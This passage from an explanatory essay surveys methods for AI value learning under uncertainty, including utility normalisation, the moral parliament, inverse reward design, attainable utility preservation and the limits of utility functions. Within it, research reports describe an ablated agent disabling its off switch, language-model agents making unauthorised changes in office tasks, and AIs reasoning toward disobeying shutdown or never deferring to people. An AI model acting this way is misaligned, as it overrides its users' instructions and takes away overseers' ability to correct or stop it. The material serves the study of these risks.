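The last two columns stay the same whatever multiplier the designers used for U1, but they depend on which plans are available. Suppose the assistant thinks of plan D, emptying the beds and burning the owner's tomato seed. It is worth −10 under U1, 0 under U2 and 3 under U3, so no candidate favours it. But it doubles U1's range, which halves the weight of U1's preference for B over C. With equal ranges, plan C now averages 0.79 and plan B 0.74. Equal variances also switch the choice to C, by 0.74 to 0.64. Decision theory normally requires that adding an option nobody would take not change the choice among the others, and Newberry and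 Ord mention this kind of conflict with it. Designers could prevent the switch by calculating the scales once, over a fixed list of outcomes, but they would have to decide what goes on the list.

The two procedures can also give the same candidate very different amounts of influence. Suppose there are 100 plans, of which half are good according to one candidate and only one is good according to another. Equalizing ranges sets the gap between good and bad plans to 1 for both candidates. Equalizing variances sets it to 2 for the first and about 10 for the second, which gives the more selective candidate much more influence over whether its one good plan is chosen. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who studied such procedures, thought equalizing variances was the most promising.

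*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys proposals for comparing theories by finding something they agree on. Jacob Ross, for example, uses the difference in value between two undisputed outcomes as a common unit. If a cracked pane were equally bad under all three greenhouse candidates, but the enlarged U1 recorded the loss as 20 and the others as 2, dividing U1 by ten would restore the original scales. This can't work for candidates that have nothing in common, such as a theory that values only happiness and one that values only virtue, because neither gives an exchange rate between the two.

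The same article describes a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr that does without theories altogether. The agent asks how good each act really is, and assigns a probability to each possible answer λ:

value(a) = Σ_λ P(the true value of a is λ) · λ

For the greenhouse, plan A has an equal chance of being worth 10, 0 or 3, which gives 4.33 again. Plan B has a two-thirds chance of being worth 6 and a one-third chance of being worth 7, which gives 6.33. Although the calculation does not refer to tomatoes or enjoyment, treating a 6 that comes from tomatoes as equal to a 6 that comes from enjoyment still needs justification, and if the first possible value of plan A were 100, plan A would win again. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* makes this objection in general terms, though it argues that Carr's method can still be put into practice.

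### A parliament of candidates

Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour a system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so that a majority can't ignore the other delegates.

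Suppose each greenhouse candidate has ten of 30 delegates. If the three groups of delegates make no deal, each votes for its own favourite, and the three plans have equal chances. The second row of the table shows a deal in which 27 delegates vote for plan B and three for plan C.

| | Expected value under U1 | Under U2 | Under U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5.33 | 4.33 | 6.33 |
| 27 votes for B, three for C | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
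| Plan B for certain | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The delegates for U3 would reject plan B for certain, but all three groups gain from the deal. Multiplying U1 by ten wouldn't affect the negotiation, because each group compares only its own numbers. Stakes can still matter, since delegates may trade votes on a question they care little about for votes on one they care about more.

The result depends on what happens if talks fail, and on which deals the delegates think of. The voting rule is also risky for a value learner, because a harmful candidate with 2% of the delegates has a 2% chance of determining the action unless the other delegates can offer its delegates a deal they prefer.

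### Weights that vary with the action

All these methods give a candidate the same weight whichever action the agent is considering. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that the weight should also reflect how reliably a theory can judge the action in question. In its example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either the insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. The country is under blockade, and the insulin may save many lives if the blockade lasts. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will.

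In one version, the robot gives a weight of 0.6 to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences. It gives the other 0.4 to two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculated consequences elsewhere. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, so its judgement of the right room needs no calculation. For every judgement that does need calculation, the robot multiplies the weight by 0.1. It then rescales the weights for each room to sum to one.

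| | Left room: insulin | Right room: patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1, with weight 0.60 | 0, with weight 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4, with weight 0.40 | 3, with weight 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, yet the robot goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory prefers should win. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of the adjustment methods they study can produce such violations. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. For example, the University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of its six largest departments. This happened mainly because women were more likely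 to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

The comparison doesn't show whether the robot chose well. If two-level utilitarianism rated the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, its preference would be just as strong, but the totals would become 1 and 0 and the robot would go left. Adding a constant to one candidate's ratings never changes the choice in an ordinary average, but it can when the weights vary with the action, so designers would have to justify each candidate's zero point as well as its scale. A value learner could instead account for its doubts about the blockade when predicting each action's outcome, and use the same candidate weights for both rooms. An option that every candidate prefers would then always win.

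### A small share for every candidate

The exact weights may matter less when resources are vast. Bostrom suggests that if a modest amount of resources can largely satisfy human values, a superintelligence with access to many galaxies needs only to give those values some weight. This idea parallels his mixture of priors, but applies to goals.

Suppose an AI's utility is 99% the share of resources it turns into paperclips and 1% the satisfaction of human values. If x is the share it spends on people, let their satisfaction be

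x / (x + 0.000001)

so that a millionth of all resources satisfies them halfway. The AI does best by setting aside about one ten-thousandth of its resources for people, which satisfies them to 99%. But if satisfaction simply equals x, the AI gives people nothing, because every unit of resources adds 99 times as much to its utility as paperclips.

The second case is Bostrom's first limit, where no quantity of resources is enough, as on the utilitarian view that each additional happy mind adds the same amount of value. He thinks there is still a weaker case for diversification here, because one structure can sometimes satisfy two values at once. He imagines that the value of the world depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If the designers pick one meaning at random, they have a 50% chance of a world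 with no value. If they reward both, the AI may find something that does both fairly efficiently. A design that achieved 90% of the maximum on each measure would produce 90% of the possible value whichever meaning was right, compared with an average of 50% for the random choice.

A second limit is that some components may be harmful. Adding a neutral goal to the mixture takes only a fraction of the resources away from people. But if a component assigned positive value to suffering and was as easy to satisfy as human values in the first case, the AI would satisfy it almost completely too, even at a weight of 1%.

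Bostrom also warns that the resulting world would probably contain no ducks, since mixing definitions doesn't help define a difficult concept. He would prefer a utility function that refers to whatever "duck-like" really means, because that would give the AI a reason to find out, which a fixed mixture does not.

### Treating the written goal as evidence

An agent can also avoid actions that might be very bad under some plausible candidate. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. Their robot treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants and takes into account where she expected the robot to work.

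In the example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She has only grass and dirt paths in mind when she writes the reward, but the robot later comes across lava. It assumes that she was likely to write a particular reward to the extent that

exp(β · true reward earned in the expected environment by a robot that follows the written reward)

is large, where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Since the expected environment contains no lava, a candidate that penalises lava heavily explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The written reward therefore leaves the robot uncertain about lava.

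Averaging the candidates' scores would ignore this uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidates from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case score across the sample. In simulated grids where 5% of the squares were lava, a robot that planned this way entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, because it headed for a target that both sensors identified.

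The researchers then removed the robot's lava detector and gave it 50 raw measurements of each square. The method worked about as well as before when Alice's reward was a direct function of these measurements. It did worse when her reward used a classifier whose only labels were grass, dirt and target. This case is harder because the robot had to find weights on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

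A cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about anything it doesn't recognise. The class must also contain something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wanted.

### When some candidate opposes every action

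A worst-case rule ignores probabilities but depends on each candidate's zero point. In the greenhouse example, the worst scores of plans A, B and C are 0, 6 and 0, so the rule picks B. Subtracting 10 from every value of U3 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the worst scores become −7, −4 and 0, so the rule picks C instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each score against a reference point. If it is the option of doing nothing, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

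minᵢ [Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(do nothing)]

and acts only if that value is positive. Suppose an empty greenhouse is worth 2 under each candidate. Plan B then gains at least 4 whichever candidate is correct, while plans A and C could each lose 2, so the assistant chooses B. In the experiments, a different reference point worked best, the average features of the paths the robot would have taken in the environment Alice expected. The researchers think this was because the new environments were so similar to that one.

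If designers add a candidate that values only a low heating bill and rates every plan 1 point below an empty greenhouse, an assistant using a worst-case rule leaves the greenhouse empty, even if this candidate's probability is one in a million. If the class contains every function of complete histories, then for any plan, some candidate gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to the history that plan would produce, so the agent never acts. The more candidates designers add to protect against omissions, the closer a worst-case rule comes to ruling out every action.

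Applying the worst-case rule to a sample of candidates makes it less sensitive to very improbable ones. In a sample of 100, a candidate with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 10,000 samples, while one with a probability of 5% appears in more than 99% of them. But an equally improbable candidate that correctly assigns low utility to a disaster is just as likely to be left out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for a whole path. A single sampled candidate then needs to be right only about lava, not about every type of terrain.

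### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can protect V even if V isn't in the class. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give an agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could go on to achieve by the standard of auxiliary function i if it took action a now. The agent maximises

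R(a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(do nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, and doing nothing leaves 10 attainable under each. If draining the village well would reduce these figures to 4 and 7, the changes sum to 9 and the penalty is λ × 9/20. With λ = 0.67, that is about 0.3, so the assistant won't drain the well for a gain of 0.2.

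The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the agent in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Five random functions were enough to keep it from trapping the crate, probably because an irreversible change reduces what the agent can achieve under many different goals, including the correct one.

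The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that gets switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The full version, which planned several steps ahead, left the switch alone and passed all five tests. A version without that planning disabled the switch, as did one that penalised only losses. The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. In the test worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every attainable value to zero, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

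*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which an agent earns points by building or removing patterns of cells. Side effects are damage to fragile green patterns, which the main reward ignores. The agent had a single auxiliary function, produced by a network that had learned to compress images of the game. The table compares this agent with an ordinary one.

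| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

One auxiliary function worked better than four or eight, the opposite of the result in the small worlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

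*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that AUP protects the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. If the greenhouse assistant had its own water tank, draining the village well might not affect what the assistant could achieve, and the penalty would then be close to zero however much the villagers suffered.

Current agents still cause side effects while doing what someone asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate averaged 8.4% on tasks designed to elicit such changes, even when the instructions were unambiguous.

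*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty for agents of this kind. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. The penalty increases after each harmful outcome and decreases after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a level the user chooses. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the chosen ones. The adjustment requires someone or something to recognise harm after it happens, so an assistant that drained the well would become more cautious only if its feedback included the dry well as a loss.

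## Whether human values fit any class of utility functions

Every method so far assumes that some utility function V represents what the designers or users want. The usual support for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It says that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, summarise the conditions:

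- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: preferences vary smoothly with probabilities, which rules out one outcome being infinitely better than another.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both options doesn't change which one the person prefers.

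If people's considered values break these conditions, there may be no V for any class to contain.

### What choices leave out

People's choices break the conditions, but Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thinks utility functions have worse problems. They represent what a person picks but not why. In a test called Less Is More, a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray of five, even though they understand the rule. A learner that took their choices at face value would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

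Wanting something also differs from liking it. The two depend on separate brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Choices mostly reveal wanting, but Sotala suspects that liking matters more, since people can crave things they don't enjoy. A utility function doesn't explain how values change or how they extend to new situations, such as when airplanes raised the question of whether landowners own the air above their land.

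Sotala proposes that a person's values are concepts that carry good or bad feelings because the situations they group together brought rewards in the past. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to value states that lead to reward. DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, for example, learned similar representations for Space Invaders screens of similar value, even when the screens looked different. Feelings also adjust to circumstances, as learned values should. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it before tasting it again.

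A value learner could therefore learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. To keep the learner from rewriting people's brains to make everything rewarding, Sotala would have it check its own actions against their present values.

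This method still ranks outcomes, so it is more a theory of where candidates come from than a replacement for utility functions. Sotala admits that the theory is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

### Four principles that cannot all hold

Careful moral judgement can conflict with the conditions too. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) bases its argument on theorems in population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. Four worlds can illustrate one of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

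| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| X | The same 10 at 101, and 990 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Y | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Four principles each seem plausible:

- Adding lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a world worse. So X is at least as good as W.
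- If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, an equal world slightly above the lower level is at least as good. So Y is at least as good as X.
- Of two equal worlds of the same size, the one where everyone is better off is better. So Z is better than Y.
- Some world of very happy people is at least as good as any world where lives are barely worth living. If W is such a world, it is at least as good as Z.

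Together these four principles imply that W is better than itself, so no utility function can satisfy all of them. A function that adds up welfare violates the last principle, and one that averages welfare violates the first.

Learning from people doesn't remove the conflict, because their judgements about pairs of worlds can contain the same cycle. Someone could keep a utility function by rejecting one of the principles, as some philosophers do. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a powerful system while people agree so little about which principle to reject. The theorem therefore leaves open whether V exists, but any V must violate a principle many people find compelling.

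Eckersley recommends objectives that include uncertainty. One kind leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that such an objective must leave at least two pairs in a cycle unranked. If only W and Z were unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that Z is better than W.

The other kind assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one probability must be 1/4 or more. A value learner could reach this minimum with four equally likely candidates that each break a different principle. But Dewey's formula would combine them into a single ranking, which would certainly break at least one principle. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best only if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and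 otherwise asking for supervision.

He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception may cover the most important case, since people who switch an AI off could threaten every objective it is considering.

### Options that nobody can rank

Leaving pairs of options unranked means giving up completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without valuing them equally, which is called a preferential gap. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would make the person prefer that country, but with a preferential gap it may not.

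Several utility functions together can represent a gap. Suppose the greenhouse owner cares about both tomatoes and enjoyment and has no exchange rate between them. Plan A (tomatoes only) scores 10 for tomatoes and 3 for enjoyment, or (10, 3). Plan B (mixed planting) scores (6, 6), and plan C (flowers and seats) scores (0, 10). One plan is better than another if it scores at least as high on both counts and higher on one, so none of these three is better than another. Adding a chair to plan A raises its score to (10, 4), which makes it better than the original plan A but still not better than plan C.

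The owner values both tomatoes and enjoyment, so neither function alone is correct, and averaging them would impose an exchange rate she doesn't have. If she wanted only one of the two, the assistant could ask her which, and her answer would identify the correct function. A value learner can still be uncertain about which set of functions describes her, but each candidate in its class is then a set of functions rather than a single one.

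Some decision theorists argue that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it open to exploitation. Suppose the owner has plan A with the chair and swaps it for plan C, then swaps plan C for plan A without the chair. She has no preference between the options in either swap, but she has lost the chair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and Petersen showing that she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. An agent therefore doesn't need complete preferences to avoid this kind of loss, but if it has gaps, it must remember its past options.

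### Forced choices and absolute priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies what happens when an AI ignores such gaps. In its running example, a customer asks an online retailer to refund a defective product. An employee can pay at once, refuse, or have the product sent back for assessment. The outcomes differ in cash flow and in whether they comply with the company's returns policy.

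The model is a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The employee's message is a set of preferences between acts. The AI learns from these preferences, suggests an act, and then has the same choices as in the off-switch game. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, an AI that kept only its best estimate of the employee's utility function never let the employee decide.

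The paper's second claim is that rational people look irrational when they are forced to choose between options they can't compare. Suppose the greenhouse owner must choose between plans A and C, and she gives tomatoes a weight of w and enjoyment a weight of 1 − w. She picks plan A if w is above about 0.41, so if her weight varies around that figure, she picks plan A on some days and plan C on others. An assistant that assumes she has one utility function treats this variation as error, and if it is also certain what that function is, it never defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting people say they can't compare two options removes this problem.

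An assistant could distinguish this kind of inconsistency from ordinary noise. The owner always prefers plan A with the chair to plan A without it, whatever her weights. Under the noisy model of choice with β = 1 and equal weights, she would choose plan A without the chair about 38% of the time.

Benavoli and colleagues also show that an AI can learn several utilities at once. A simulated person had two hidden utilities and kept both options whenever one option was better on the first utility and the other was better on the second. From 100 choices, the method recovered two utilities that would produce the same choices.

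Their third claim concerns continuity. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 1, an AI that could finish 101 more tasks by disobeying would disobey. Making obedience infinitely valuable doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would be worth infinity and the AI couldn't choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans first by obedience and uses the number of finished tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of smaller gains adds up to the larger one.

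Absolute priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might forbid an AI to drive, because any journey could cause a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown order clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty. But if every plan slightly changes the chance that the AI will receive or obey the order, plans may never tie exactly on the shutdown priority, and the AI would ignore its tasks altogether. Benavoli and colleagues leave the implementation of such a utility to future work.

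### Many people with conflicting values

*Desiderata for a model of human values* recommends understanding one person's values before trying to combine those of many. With many people, every person's utility function counts, just as both utility functions count when the owner has two goals. If an AI ranks one outcome above another only when everyone agrees, it leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked.

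A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi closes these gaps. If every person and the AI satisfy the four conditions and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose the greenhouse owner would gain 10 points from growing flowers, and each of 20 villagers would lose 1 point because the well would hold less water. If everyone has a weight of 1, the total is −10. If each villager's weight is only 0.4, the total is +2. The weights can't be inferred from the choices each person makes for themselves.

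Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the sum of everyone's preferences as the goal of alignment. They argue that optimising it would be computationally intractable and would concentrate enormous power, and that no developer has an incentive to do so impartially. Stated preferences may also be the wrong thing to add up. For example, most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but there could be good reasons to give copyright holders a veto.

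They propose aligning each AI with standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. This resembles the bargaining among candidates described earlier, except that real people do the bargaining. On this view, a good assistant helps someone understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer. A value learner could still be unsure what the standards are, so its designers would need a class of possible standards instead of possible preferences.

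*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but objects to negotiation as the remedy, because it may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. The paper proposes an objective minimum standard that no negotiation can override, even though this would rule out many preferences people have. Somebody must then decide what goes into that standard, which raises the original disagreement again.

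*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. That supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description of the field, but the sample ends too early to show whether their criticism has changed it.

### Replies in defence of utility functions

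A utility function may summarize human values well enough. In the discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant argued that no AI can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so approximating them loses little. Another answered that they wanted chocolate more consistently than they wanted their children around, but loved their children far more. A summary that gave more weight to consistent preferences would wrongly rank chocolate above the children.

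For the greenhouse, the compromise seems acceptable. If the assistant gives tomatoes and enjoyment any positive weights, it will never choose a plan that another plan beats on both counts, so the owner loses only the chance to decide for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept single reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The loss is more serious if an AI steers someone towards a career or a form of society before they have formed a preference.

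V might instead describe the values a person would reach after enough reflection. This explains why present choices can be inconsistent even though V exists, but it assumes that reflection leads to a single result. Sotala suggests that the order in which someone considers moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions, because they give less weight to an intuition after deciding against it in an earlier dilemma. If different orders lead to different values and none is more correct than the others, reflection produces a set of results, and no single one of them is V.

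The last reply is that a utility function can score whole histories, so it can express the value of keeping a promise. A reward for each separate moment can't do this unless the description of that moment includes the promise. A utility function over histories can also allow for changing values by scoring each year according to what the owner wants that year. However, this gives the assistant a reason to steer her towards wants that are easier to satisfy, much as Armstrong's agent steered its own learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same incentive for an AI whose reward depends on its instructions. They suggest preferential gaps between histories in which the instructions differ, so that the AI has no reason to prefer easier instructions.

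One participant in the discussion made the stronger claim that every program behaves as if it maximised some utility function. This is true of functions over histories, but only because they can fit any behaviour, which makes the class much wider. Suppose the greenhouse heater can be at any of ten settings on each of three days. There are 1,000 possible histories and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them good or bad, compared with 2¹⁰ ways to label the settings. Singling out one labelling therefore takes 1,000 bits of evidence instead of ten, and for 30 days it takes 10³⁰ bits.

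Designers can keep some of this flexibility with a smaller class by combining the 56 ranges of good settings with a limit of zero to three days outside the range. That gives at most 224 candidates, so fewer than eight bits are enough to choose among them. One of these candidates can represent that the seedlings survive one cold day but not two, which no labelling of single settings can. Formal languages for rules about sequences of events, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, serve the same purpose.

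Even the widest class of single functions can't represent a preferential gap, because each function either ranks one of any two histories higher or gives them equal utility. To allow for gaps, the designers must include sets of functions as candidates. Pairs drawn from those 224 functions alone would add 24,976 more candidates.
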